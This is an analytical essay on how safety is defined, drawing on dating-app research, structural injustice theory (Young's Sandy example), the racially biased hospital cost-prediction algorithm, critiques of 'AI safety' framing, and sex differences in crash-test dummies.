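| A recorded "yes" before sex | Disputes about consent | Anyone who changes their mind later |

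People object to two kinds of identity check. Some show a user's legal name to other users, which could lead a former partner to someone in hiding. Others show an identity document only to the company, which avoids that danger, but the company holds the document and may lose it. When hackers broke into Ashley Madison, a dating service for people having affairs, the personal details of about 37 million users became public. Tinder's photo check, which compares faces, was optional, so anyone who wanted to deceive people could decline it.

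Background checks also protect people less than they seem to. In 2021 Tinder's parent company, Match Group, invested in a service that would search public records for arrests, convictions and restraining orders. Few sexual assaults end in a conviction, so a check based on convictions would presumably miss most men who have committed sexual assault. Searching arrest records would identify more of them, but would also flag people whom the police had arrested without good reason.

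In the same year, police in New South Wales proposed that they have access to a portal of sexual assaults reported on Tinder, which the company later declined. Stardust and colleagues accept that the police may need particular messages as evidence and can obtain them with a warrant. They object to general access, partly because survivors would no longer decide whether to involve the police. They also mention a New South Wales constable who used a police database to look up a woman he was dating. Afsaneh Rigot found that police in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia were using dating apps to entrap gay and trans people, and that prosecutors relied on the victims' photographs and chats.

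The head of the New South Wales police also suggested an app on which two people would record their consent before sex. A similar Danish app offered to do this in under 30 seconds. But consent to one act doesn't cover others, and either person can withdraw it at any time. The record would show only that someone once pressed a button, yet a defence lawyer could still present it to a jury as evidence of consent.

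Stardust and colleagues argue convincingly about who might suffer, but they do not weigh those dangers against the benefits. If a photo check stopped a thousand frauds and exposed one person to a stalker, the harm to that person would be serious, but many users would still want the check. Making it optional could serve both groups, as long as users did not start to suspect anyone who had not taken it.

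### Asking users about their data

Stardust and colleagues want apps to seek consent for what they do with data, rather than record consent to sex. Users would choose how an app collects, stores and shares their information, and could change their minds. They could refuse to let the company sell it or pass it to the police. People who reported abuse would know what the company could do and what it had done. The company would ask survivors what they needed instead of making automatic referrals to the police.

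There was already some legal pressure in this direction. In January 2021 the Norwegian data protection authority announced that it planned to fine the gay dating app Grindr 100 million kroner for sharing users' locations and profile data with advertisers. Merely being on Grindr reveals something about a person's sexuality. The regulator said that Grindr had not properly informed its users about the sharing and had pressured them into agreeing to it.

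The proposal could have the same problem as the consent apps. Many people accept privacy policies without reading them, so their consent can mean as little as a recorded "yes" before sex. Specific choices that are easy to reverse would be much better, but even then, a user who withdraws permission cannot retrieve data the company has already sold.

Consent also works less well when other people's safety is involved. Suppose five women separately report the same man for rape, and none of them wants to go to the police. The app can ban him, but he can join another one. Giving each survivor control respects her wishes, and she may have good reasons to expect bad treatment in court, but it doesn't settle what the company owes the next woman he meets. The company might warn other apps without naming the women who reported him, though he could then have trouble challenging a false accusation.

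### How "intersubjective" changed its meaning

Stardust and colleagues call their conception of safety "intersubjective", a word they take from Möller, Hansson and Peterson, who are philosophers of risk, not feminist theorists. Those three use it, as Möller did in 2005, for judgements that rest on shared evidence.

Stardust and colleagues begin with this sense, but then explain intersubjective safety as a comparison between situations, where one is "at least as safe as" another. In the philosophers' work, these are separate ideas. Someone can make an intersubjective judgement about a single bridge without comparing it to anything. Later in the article, intersubjective safety seems to mean safety that depends on who a person is and whom they are dealing with. By the end, Stardust and colleagues ask whose sexualities society considers safe.

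De and colleagues go further and cite both works as feminist literature in which safety is "dynamic and intersubjective". They say inclusion, care, transparency, accountability, epistemic uncertainty and structural injustice all shape it. Of these, only epistemic uncertainty is central to the philosophers' argument. Their article is about probability and evidence and contains little about care or injustice.

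The two senses are mostly compatible, because one is about how people can know that something is safe and the other is about what its safety depends on. For example, "Showing legal names endangers women who are hiding from former partners" is a claim about relations between people, and anyone can look for evidence of it. Möller's preference for expert judgement could bring the two senses into conflict, but a woman who has lived with a violent man is often the leading expert on what he will do next. Her knowledge can count as evidence alongside other people's.

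They do conflict if "intersubjective" means that people are safe whenever they agree that they are. Stardust and colleagues repeat the philosophers' example of people who feel safer carrying a gun, although gun owners are more likely than others to be killed or injured. Everyone in a household might share that feeling and be mistaken. Under the original sense, someone could use the statistics to correct them.

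Stardust and colleagues also give too little evidence for their suggestion that dating through an app is arguably at least as safe as other dating. Their reason is that relationships that begin offline can also lead to crime and ill health. This shows that the same kinds of harm occur in both, but comparing their safety requires knowing how often those harms occur in each.

### Safety without the police

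Measures that protect one group can threaten another, and policing is the most familiar example. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports interviews about a tool that predicts where crime will happen. Police and academics thought that a police presence made people safer. Some people from community organisations saw it only as enforcement, and one dismissed the idea that anyone could be frightened out of "crimes of poverty". Both groups may be right about their own experience. Officers whose patrols reassure a shopkeeper may also repeatedly search a teenager who has done nothing wrong.

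Apps such as Nextdoor and Citizen, which let neighbours exchange alerts about crime, raise the same problem. Chordia, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Building the Beloved Community* that these apps can help users feel safe, but also encourage suspicion of Black and homeless people. To explore an alternative, they studied an Atlanta neighbourhood of about 3,000 people, under the pseudonym Jackson Grove, where residents could call a neighbourhood social worker about safety incidents. The researchers interviewed 17 people who had done so, and also followed the neighbourhood's Facebook group.

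They conclude that designers should focus less on protecting users from other people, and more on meeting everyone's basic needs and building relationships in which people can hold each other to account. If a man is sleeping in a shop doorway, an alert warns the neighbours about him, whereas a social worker can try to find him somewhere to live, which might make both him and the shopkeeper safer.

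Chordia and colleagues chose Jackson Grove because it was unusual, and their interviewees had all been willing to call a social worker. The interviews cannot show whether injuries or thefts fell, or how the results would compare with those of calling the police. It is also unclear who should come when someone is breaking down a door, and a community that wants to manage without the police needs an answer even if most of its calls are about something else.

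People with different stakes can sometimes discuss such questions in detail. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a group that assessed police uses of AI and attached many conditions to each use. The group did not endorse any of the uses, even those it classed as low risk, and the paper warns police forces and sellers against citing the results as community approval.

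In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025) take their examples of community-based safety from the road. They discuss the Pan-American Highway, the Green Book, and the Virgen del Carmen, a patron saint of transport workers, rather than the seat belts and traffic laws that AI researchers like to cite. The Green Book was a guide that listed places that would serve Black motorists in the segregated United States. Even a perfectly engineered car would have been little help to a family if nobody would sell them petrol at night. The guide also let travellers share the work of staying safe, because when one found a place, others did not have to search for it.

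Becerra Sandoval and Jing describe safety as a "felt and lived practice" more than a measurable, objective fact. The Green Book, a travel guide for Black motorists, partly supports this view. Its readers knew things that road engineers did not, but its value depended on accurate entries, because a wrong one could leave a family stranded in a hostile town. The view is harder to apply to an image of the Virgin in a bus driver's cab, which may give him courage and a bond with other drivers but won't repair his brakes. Feelings still matter, because fear is unpleasant and keeps people at home.

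Community-based safety can also suit the makers of a dangerous product. Kroll and colleagues describe how the car industry promoted an idea of safety that included drivers' behaviour and road design but left out the car. Becerra Sandoval and Jing sensibly propose community tools only for situations where system-based measures fall short. The Green Book helped Black travellers live with segregation, but it took the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to make it illegal for hotels to turn them away.

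### What an engineer could build

Relational accounts can guide some of what engineers build, so the common complaint that they offer no such guidance is only partly fair. Several requests from the dating-app studies could be written into an ordinary specification and tested by a competent team: a reporting tool that is easy to find, a list of helplines for the user's own country, and a way to stop a reported man from reappearing among a woman's matches.

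Talking to people can also reveal hazards that existing safety frameworks do not cover. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had local participants try to get harmful pictures out of AI image generators. The participants found problems missing from those frameworks, including images that broke religious norms, ignored local customs or contained symbols that people there would find ominous. Engineers can add such cases to their tests. But it is debatable whether an offensive picture is a safety problem or a different kind of fault, and treating every breach of a religious norm as harm would give the strictest believers much control over what everyone else can create.

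The requests are harder to meet when they conflict. Many lesbian, bisexual and queer women in Albury's study complained that apps kept showing them to men, even when they had asked to see only women. Max, who is trans-masculine, lost all his matches and messages on Bumble when he changed his listed gender, probably because of a rule against false identities. Stricter checks on gender might help the women but would make things worse for people like Max. Letting users keep their messages when they change their details would remove some of the conflict, but someone would still have to choose between the remaining requests, however carefully they listened to both sides.

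*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) draws on feminist thought and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through others. Dignum argues that a requirement such as transparency should not have one definition for every AI system, because what it demands depends on how people use the system. A patient and a hospital's auditor do need different explanations of the same diagnosis. But if each developer defines transparency to suit its own case, outsiders cannot easily compare two products, so a regulator would probably still want a minimum standard for all of them.

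Sometimes the best answer to a safety problem is not to build anything. In *The Safest Woman Alive*, Öhlund and Strohmayer tell the story of a woman getting ready for a walk with a collection of personal safety devices from design research. They think designers concentrate too much on equipping individual women. Each device may be useful, but she also has to carry, charge and remember it, which adds to her safety work and does nothing about the men who threaten her.

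In *Reimagining AI for Gender-Based Violence through Care*, Saxler (2026) applies care ethics to AI safety products, such as chatbots for survivors and emergency apps. Saxler held three online workshops with a total of 30 women in the United Kingdom. The participants doubted that AI could offer the sympathetic, personal support that survivors need, and worried about what companies would do with their data. They preferred better street lighting, shelters, human support, and services that walk people home.

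Saxler concludes that "scaling safety scales harms", because a larger system needs more data, surveillance and energy. The workshops are reasonable evidence of what these women wanted, although many of them already knew a good deal about AI. Saxler did not measure any product's energy use, so the workshops are weak evidence about the environment. Scale also has advantages. A chatbot can answer at any hour in a village with no shelter, and the participants saw that it could make a first disclosure easier, though they were less sure that it could keep that disclosure private.

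Some researchers try to combine the two approaches. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes designing an AI system with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who respond to harm without relying on prisons. The goal is technology that follows a community's own way of reaching decisions. This gives engineers a procedure instead of a specification. The process is slow because the practitioners have to take time away from the people they help. A walk-home service also depends on people giving their time, since somebody has to be out on the street at two in the morning. If the volunteers are mostly women, they take on the safety work of the people they accompany and still have to get home themselves.

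## Structural injustice and who answers for harm

Most of the dangers that feminist writers describe come from a particular person, such as a stalker, a violent husband or an officer who keeps searching the same teenager. Iris Marion Young, who criticised protection in return for obedience, also wrote about people who come to serious harm even though nobody they deal with treats them badly. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) gives the example of Sandy, a fictional single mother.

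Sandy lives with her two children in a run-down building in the city centre. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. When a developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums, she has to leave. A letting agent goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord, like most there, wants a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy no longer has the money, and the family may soon be homeless.

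Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice, meaning a harm that results from social processes in which many people take part, usually by following ordinary rules. Affluent professionals who want to live near the centre give developers a reason to convert old buildings, and planners decided long ago where the roads and bus routes would go. None of them meant to make Sandy homeless, and nobody can trace her eviction to any one buyer's decision. In Young's view Sandy isn't at fault, since she works steadily and looks after her children. Nor is her situation bad luck like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing mostly to the market.

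Young calls Sandy's situation an injustice, though some people would call it a misfortune. She gives reasons, but mostly assumes the point for the rest of the lecture. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) adds that the situation is unjust because Sandy lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that left her without a secure home.

### Liability and social connection

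People usually assign responsibility for harm by looking for whoever caused it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Young calls this the liability model and proposes another alongside it, which she first called political responsibility and later the social connection model.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Whoever caused the harm, which usually clears the other suspects | Everyone whose actions feed the process, sometimes including its victims |
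| What went wrong | Someone departed from an acceptable norm | The accepted norms themselves produce the harm |
| Purpose | Mainly to punish or compensate for the past | Mainly to change what happens next |
| What it requires | A definite penalty or payment | A result, with discretion about how to pursue it |
| Who has to act | Each liable party, for its own part | Many people together, often through politics |

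Young keeps the liability model for cases that fit it. Banks that refuse to lend in certain districts and landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment. But a city that punished every such bank and landlord could still have too few cheap flats. Young also thinks blame makes people defensive, which is a drawback when a remedy needs their cooperation.

Although it may seem harsh, Young gives Sandy a share of the responsibility because Sandy has more reason than most to want change and knows things about the housing market that officials don't. Her share carries no blame, so it does not excuse anyone else.

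### When everyone is responsible

If buyers, lenders, planners and tenants all share responsibility, each can wait for the others to act. Because they can also decide for themselves what to do, it is hard to show that anyone has failed. Young considers the related objection that the model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people should set priorities by their connection to an injustice, their power over it, the privileges they gain from it and their interest in ending it. For example, a planning official has power, while a wealthy flat-buyer has little power but could bear the cost of reform without hardship.

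This is useful advice for people who already want to help, but it puts little pressure on those who don't. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli make this point in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Suppose a city could build 1,000 cheap flats a year and builds none for 20 years. If responsibility is only forward-looking, the city begins year 21 with no more to make up for than a city of equal means that built them all. A government that wastes its money might even owe less than a careful one, because it has less capacity left.

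Barry and Ferracioli also think Young gave up on liability too quickly. She assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without them, but courts don't always require this. If two people light separate fires that merge and destroy a house, both are liable even if either fire alone would have destroyed it, and blaming one person does not clear the other. Barry and Ferracioli trace Sandy's situation largely to politicians who chose how much to spend on social housing and whether to let investors keep homes empty.

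The argument works well against politicians but is less convincing against flat-buyers, who, unlike arsonists, have done nothing that most people consider wrong. Barry and Ferracioli would hold people liable if they help to sustain unjust rules and could find out about reforms and support them without great sacrifice. That covers many of the people Young wanted to include, so the two models may be closer in practice than the dispute suggests.

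The political theorist Maeve McKeown, in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), answers the worry about waiting for others by making responsibility depend on power. She distinguishes three types of structural injustice. It is *pure* if nobody intends it, could foresee it or could remedy it. It is *avoidable* if powerful people could foresee and remedy it but don't, and *deliberate* if they keep it going because they benefit. She doubts that many cases, or even any, are pure. Ordinary participants still have the blameless responsibility that Young described, but powerful ones who fail to act, or who profit from the injustice, can be morally blamed.

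McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable, because governments and landlords know about the housing shortage and have ways to ease it. She draws on Matthew Desmond's research on eviction. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A legal aid scheme that ran in the South Bronx from 2005 to 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of its cases. The scheme shows that a city has options, though the figure would mean more alongside the rate for similar families without a lawyer, and a lawyer might not have helped Sandy, whose final obstacle was a deposit.

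McKeown's answer works well for governments, which can no longer avoid responsibility by pointing out that many others contributed to the harm. It is harder to apply to individual landlords. McKeown accepts that one person's action makes no difference to the structure of a housing market, so a landlord who cuts the rent helps a few tenants but doesn't reduce the shortage. Governments have the power to relieve many injustices but lack the resources to relieve them all at once, so neglecting one may be reasonable. McKeown's focus on power identifies who should act first, but somebody still has to judge whether a powerful party had a good excuse for not acting.

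In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin also bases responsibility on power, but means people's power to transform structures from within, through the roles those structures give them, such as tenant, official or doctor. On this view, less powerful people have more to do than wait for a government to act.

### An algorithm that predicted costs well

US hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses one widely used product. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

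The researchers had the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. All the patients had insurance. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The software did not use race. From a year of insurance claims, it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated that figure as a measure of need. Let R be a patient's score, C the next year's cost, H the number of active chronic illnesses, and E[ ] an average. The researchers found that

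E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Black and white patients with the same score later had similar medical costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

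Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the gap was $1,801 a year. Suppose each illness leads to $3,000 of treatment for a white patient and $2,500 for a Black patient, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses. A Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $10,000 and needs a fifth to qualify. Even perfectly accurate cost predictions would still exclude the Black patient with four illnesses.

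Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic, leave work or find childcare. Some Black patients distrust the health system, partly because of past abuses, and some doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Much of this looks like the structural process Young describes, though some of it looks like ordinary discrimination.

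To measure the effect on referrals, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. The benchmark is demanding because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information that no software has in advance.

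Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Filling the same number of places with the patients whose predicted health was worst would have given 29.2%.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three versions of the software on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each had to predict.

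| What the software predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, and no version used race. But the new top group accounted for less of the hospital's future spending. An administrator who mainly wanted to save money might therefore have had a reason to keep the old target, although the researchers note that these programmes do not reduce costs overall.

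After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They began working together, without payment, on a better version for later release.

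The 84% refers to errors in the scores and does not show that anyone became healthier. A count of illnesses is also an imperfect target because it comes from medical records, which can miss diabetes in someone who rarely sees a doctor. If Black patients have less access to care, part of the original bias could remain after the change.

The problem also went beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated the ten most widely used tools and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer had followed its industry's normal practice, so the case is a good test of the two models of responsibility.

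In a chapter of the collection edited with McKeown, Jude Browne treats untraceability as a defining feature of structural injustice, but argues that a structural injustice can over time become one that involves somebody's fault. The choice of target seems to have made that change in October 2019. Before then, a hospital manager could plausibly have said that nobody had noticed the problem. A manager who has read the study and still uses predicted cost to find the sickest patients, without checking the results by race, can no longer plead ignorance. The gap in spending, by contrast, still has thousands of small causes, most of them hard to trace.

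### Who has to explain, and to whom

Responsibility for preventing harm differs from accountability for harm that has happened. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional board. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that accountability basically takes place after the event, even when a forum monitors the actor along the way.

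In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official open and conscientious. Someone can have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism. The manufacturer of the hospital software showed the virtue when it checked the researchers' findings and worked with them on a remedy, but it did so voluntarily. The researchers could ask questions and publish a judgement. They could not force the company to answer, and their only means of penalising it was whatever damage the article did to its reputation.

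Suppose a Black woman with badly controlled diabetes never gets a place on the programme and later loses her sight. She asks why nobody offered her extra help. Her doctor says the software gave her a low score. The hospital says it bought a standard product. The manufacturer says it sold a tool that accurately predicts costs, as intended. The insurer says its payment records were correct. All four answers are true, but all four parties could have done something to prevent the harm. If no forum can question them together, nobody has to justify the combined result. She also couldn't complain about the score unless she knew it existed, and Obermeyer and colleagues observe that many people had no idea such software was in use.

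Adding more responsible parties does not solve this, and it may make things worse by giving each of them someone else to blame. A better remedy is to decide in advance who must check for a given harm and which body they must report to. For instance, a regulator that can suspend the software could require a hospital to compare each year how ill Black and white patients with the same score are, and to explain any gap. This would also answer part of Barry and Ferracioli's objection to Young, because once a named party has a forward-looking duty and a date for reporting on it, each year of inaction counts as a failure that it has to explain.

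If the hospital is the only party that answers to the regulator, the manufacturer may take less care, and the hospital may pass the duty down to a junior analyst who cannot change the software. Company documents on AI safety are often vague about who is responsible for what.

### A thin idea of safety

In *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024), the computer scientist Deepak P argues that the label "safe" can help structurally harmful systems win acceptance. Deepak P wrote the paper soon after the British government's AI summit of November 2023, when several governments were setting up institutes and planning further summits.

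"AI safety" seemed to have three possible meanings in those initiatives. On the narrowest reading, software is safe if it does nothing unexpected, which is ordinary quality control. A somewhat stronger reading adds resistance to hackers, and a third adds that nothing undesirable *visibly* happens. Deepak P then imagines an AI system that rejects a woman's job application for reasons that track her sex or race. The software may have no bugs, and nobody has attacked it. If it gives no reasons, she has no evidence for a complaint, so the harm stays hidden. Because the safety initiatives said little about transparency, a developer could satisfy them more easily by keeping the system opaque than by opening it to scrutiny.

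Deepak P distinguishes three things a developer could disclose: the code and training data, the objectives built into the system, and the reasons for each decision. Without such disclosure, Deepak P warns, racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that holds down gig workers' pay could continue under "a veneer of safety".

The hospital software supports this better than the paper's own examples. It worked as designed, it passed its industry's accuracy test, and the patients who missed out could not see what had happened. It also complicates the remedy, because publishing the code would have shown that the software ignored race, which might have reassured people. Disclosing the objective would have been more useful, but specialists already knew about the use of cost. Researchers exposed the bias by comparing scores with patients' actual health, which required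 the hospital's records.

The paper's evidence about policy is weaker. To show that talk of AI safety had already weakened regulation, Deepak P compares a 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which mostly discussed the safety of people, with a December 2023 press release about ensuring that AI "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". But the press release is not the law itself, and it mentions fundamental rights in the same sentence as safety. The paper also doesn't identify a system that an official body certified as safe and that turned out to be structurally harmful. The hospital case makes this danger plausible, but the paper doesn't show how often it occurs.

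### Unjust or unsafe?

Someone who prefers a narrow concept of safety could agree that all these systems are wrong but call them "unjust" rather than "unsafe". This is partly the general dispute about how broadly to define "safety", but structural harm raises a further difficulty because harm can occur without injustice. Jonathan Wolff, writing in Browne and McKeown's collection, requires four things for a structural injustice: a social structure, something that keeps it in place, significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. When millions of people start shopping online, many shopkeepers lose business, but it is debatable whether anyone has treated them unjustly. If villagers heat their homes with fallen wood and the smoke makes everyone ill, the air is unsafe, though perhaps nobody has been treated unjustly.

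Treating injustice as a safety problem could weaken claims of justice. Engineers and regulators use the word "safety" in a way that allows for tolerable risk. If racial discrimination becomes a safety problem, it is natural to ask what rate of it is tolerable, and a company might announce that its software discriminates against only one applicant in 10,000. An applicant rejected because of her race has the same complaint however rare her case is. A company can also make a product safer without admitting that it owes anything to the people it has already harmed.

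Safety could also suffer, because people disagree strongly about which structures are unjust. Wolff cites research on working-class white supporters of Donald Trump, many of whom felt that immigrants and minorities were getting unfair access to resources they had lost. Campaigners against racism would reject that account, yet both groups blame the structure of society. If testers had to settle such arguments before calling a product safe, much of the public would distrust their verdicts.

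These are good reasons to keep two words, but they don't show that each case belongs under only one. The harm in the hospital case was largely physical. At the same scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients, by amounts that earlier studies link to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%. These figures indicate how ill the overlooked patients were, not how many deaths the software caused. The software had a safety fault even if, as a defender of the narrow view might say, it only failed to help patients who were already ill. A smoke alarm that works badly in some bedrooms also has a safety fault, even though it starts no fires. A safety assessor could have found the software's fault without any theory of justice, by checking whether it picked out the sickest patients in each group.

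The rejected job applicant is a clearer case of injustice than of danger, and "unsafe" describes her situation only if the word covers setbacks to a person's interests and standing. Homelessness, by contrast, would put Sandy's children in danger, but an inspector could approve every flat she visited and every lease she read without finding the cause.

The words also suggest different remedies. Wolff compares structural injustice to a structural fault in a building, where new wallpaper may hide a crack without stopping it from spreading. Changing the software's target would do more than cover a crack, because it would direct nurses to sicker patients, but it would not address the $1,801 gap between equally ill Black and white patients. The manufacturer's engineers can correct the target, but they have no authority over doctors' attitudes, bus routes or sick pay. If a hospital treats the whole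 problem as a matter of software safety, it may ask only those engineers to solve it.

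## How the power to define safety works

The hospital software passed its industry's test because the industry chose to measure how well it predicted costs, not how well it found the sickest patients. Every safety standard contains choices like this. People with money, expertise or official authority usually have the most influence over these choices, and they can leave others out without meaning to.

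A standard involves at least five choices:

1. Which losses count.
2. Which person the test represents, and in what conditions.
3. Where the threshold lies between tolerable and intolerable risk.
4. What evidence is good enough.
5. Who has to act.

Crash-test dummies illustrate all five, and researchers have a lot of data on how women and men fare in real crashes.

### Which losses count

Specialists grade crash injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). In *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) compare women's and men's odds of injuries graded 2 or higher. They work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Starting at 2 leaves out bruises, but it also leaves out most whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury that usually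 gets a 1 because it doesn't threaten life.

Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, describes whiplash as the most common and costly disabling injury for people in cars, and reports that most car models protect men from it better than women. A careful study of more serious injuries can therefore miss one of the main ways women do worse. This omission need not be deliberate, because the injury scale mainly reflects threat to life, which is what a trauma surgeon needs to know.

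The media scholar Elizabeth Ellcessor similarly argues, in *In Case of Emergency* (2022), that alarms, alerts, maps and emergency phone lines help determine which events people treat as emergencies and which they accept as normal. People treat a house fire as an emergency, but usually not a rent increase that forces a family out of the same house. In an interview with Verbilovich, Ellcessor mentions a project that treated housing as an emergency too, mapping rising rents during the Covid pandemic. Ellcessor adds that emergency systems are often meant to protect the most privileged people.

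A new product can also move the line between normal and emergency. Ellcessor's mother never knew where her child was at college and didn't worry about it. Parents who can follow a student on a phone map may now take a missing signal as a sign of danger. These examples show that the line moves, but not how much of the movement is due to media and how much to laws or budgets.

Leaving a loss out of a definition of safety can have political effects that the people who wrote the definition did not want. In *The First Civil Right* (2014), the political scientist Naomi Murakawa examines the "right to safety and security" that the Truman administration invoked in the 1940s to protect Black Americans from white mobs. As Chen (2023) summarises the argument in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, the administration defined the right as freedom from "lawless violence", which made violence by police and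 prisons look legitimate as long as it followed the rules. Reformers then worked on modernising the police instead of reducing violence, and in Murakawa's view this helped to fill America's prisons. Chen fears that talk of AI safety could have a similar effect.

Mob violence was a terrible danger, so protection from it was worth having even under a narrow definition of safety. The US prison population began its steep rise only in the 1970s, by which time other causes could have arisen. Murakawa's history is better evidence that the definition limited what reformers asked for than that it produced mass imprisonment.

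### Which person and which crash

US regulators first wrote a crash-test dummy into their rules in the 1970s. Early designers concentrated on a midsize man, then scaled the design down for a small woman and up for a large man, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). McMurray and McAvoy (2025) describe the female dummy still in use as based almost entirely on a man's body.

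Regulators test with female dummies as well as male ones. In the US, certain vehicles have to pass frontal tests with a small female dummy (Federal Register, 2025). It is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs about 49 kilograms and represents a woman smaller than about 95% of women (the fifth percentile). US rules include no dummy of an average woman. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, a plan for the government's star ratings, lists a female dummy in the driver's seat of the frontal test as a potential change.

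If size is what matters most, a car that protects both a small woman and a midsize man should also protect everyone in between. This defense of the tests is weaker if women's necks, pelvises or ankles respond differently from those of men of the same size, because a dummy modeled on a scaled-down man would not reveal the difference.

Svensson tested dummies of an average woman and an average man in rear impacts at 16 kilometres per hour, using seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, these seats had protected women and men from neck injury to different degrees. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, and one dummy's results did not adequately predict the other's. The study covered only two seats at one speed, but few others have compared dummies of both sexes with real injuries.

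An early choice of this kind also becomes expensive to change. Carmakers design belts and airbags around the existing dummy, and laboratories buy it and learn how it behaves. To build a better female dummy, NHTSA has had to sponsor new tests on women's donated bodies, covering the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs. The male reference body could therefore remain in use for decades without anyone arguing that it was the right one.

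### Where the threshold lies

*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) compared women's and men's risk of death using pairs of drivers and front passengers who had been in the same car. Women's risk was 18.3% higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but only 6.3% higher in cars from 2010 to 2020. For cars from 2015 to 2020 it was 2.9% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

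These figures cannot show whether a 6% gap is tolerable. Craig and colleagues write that the aim is to make both sexes safer, not to eliminate the difference between them. The two goals can conflict. Suppose a certain kind of crash seriously injures 14 of every 1,000 women and 10 of every 1,000 men, and a new seat belt prevents two of those injuries in each group. Both groups are safer, but the ratio of women's risk to men's rises from 1.4 to 1.5. A regulator who cares only about total injuries would approve the belt at once, while one who cares about the gap might ask for a different belt first.

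Sometimes people persuade a government to set its usual threshold aside. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the existence of something people value, such as their country, and asks for measures that ordinary rules would not allow. The attempt succeeds, and the issue is "securitised", only if the audience accepts this.

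About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, and about 3,000 died in the attacks of 11 September. The attacks led to wars and a great expansion of surveillance, in which the government acted as Young's masculine protector. Road safety stayed under ordinary rules, which officials set by weighing costs against lives. This contrast does not prove that the response to terrorism was excessive, since terrorists can plan further attacks and try to make them worse. Securitisation theory explains how exceptional measures become acceptable, whether the threat is real or imaginary.

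### What evidence is good enough

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "relations of definition" for the rules and institutions that determine what a society recognises as a risk. In *World Risk Society* (1999), he modelled the idea on Marx's relations of production, which include who owns the factories. Relations of definition include who has to prove that a product is dangerous or safe, what counts as proof, and who decides on compensation. If injured people have to prove exactly what harmed them, and there were many possible causes, everyone who contributed may escape responsibility.

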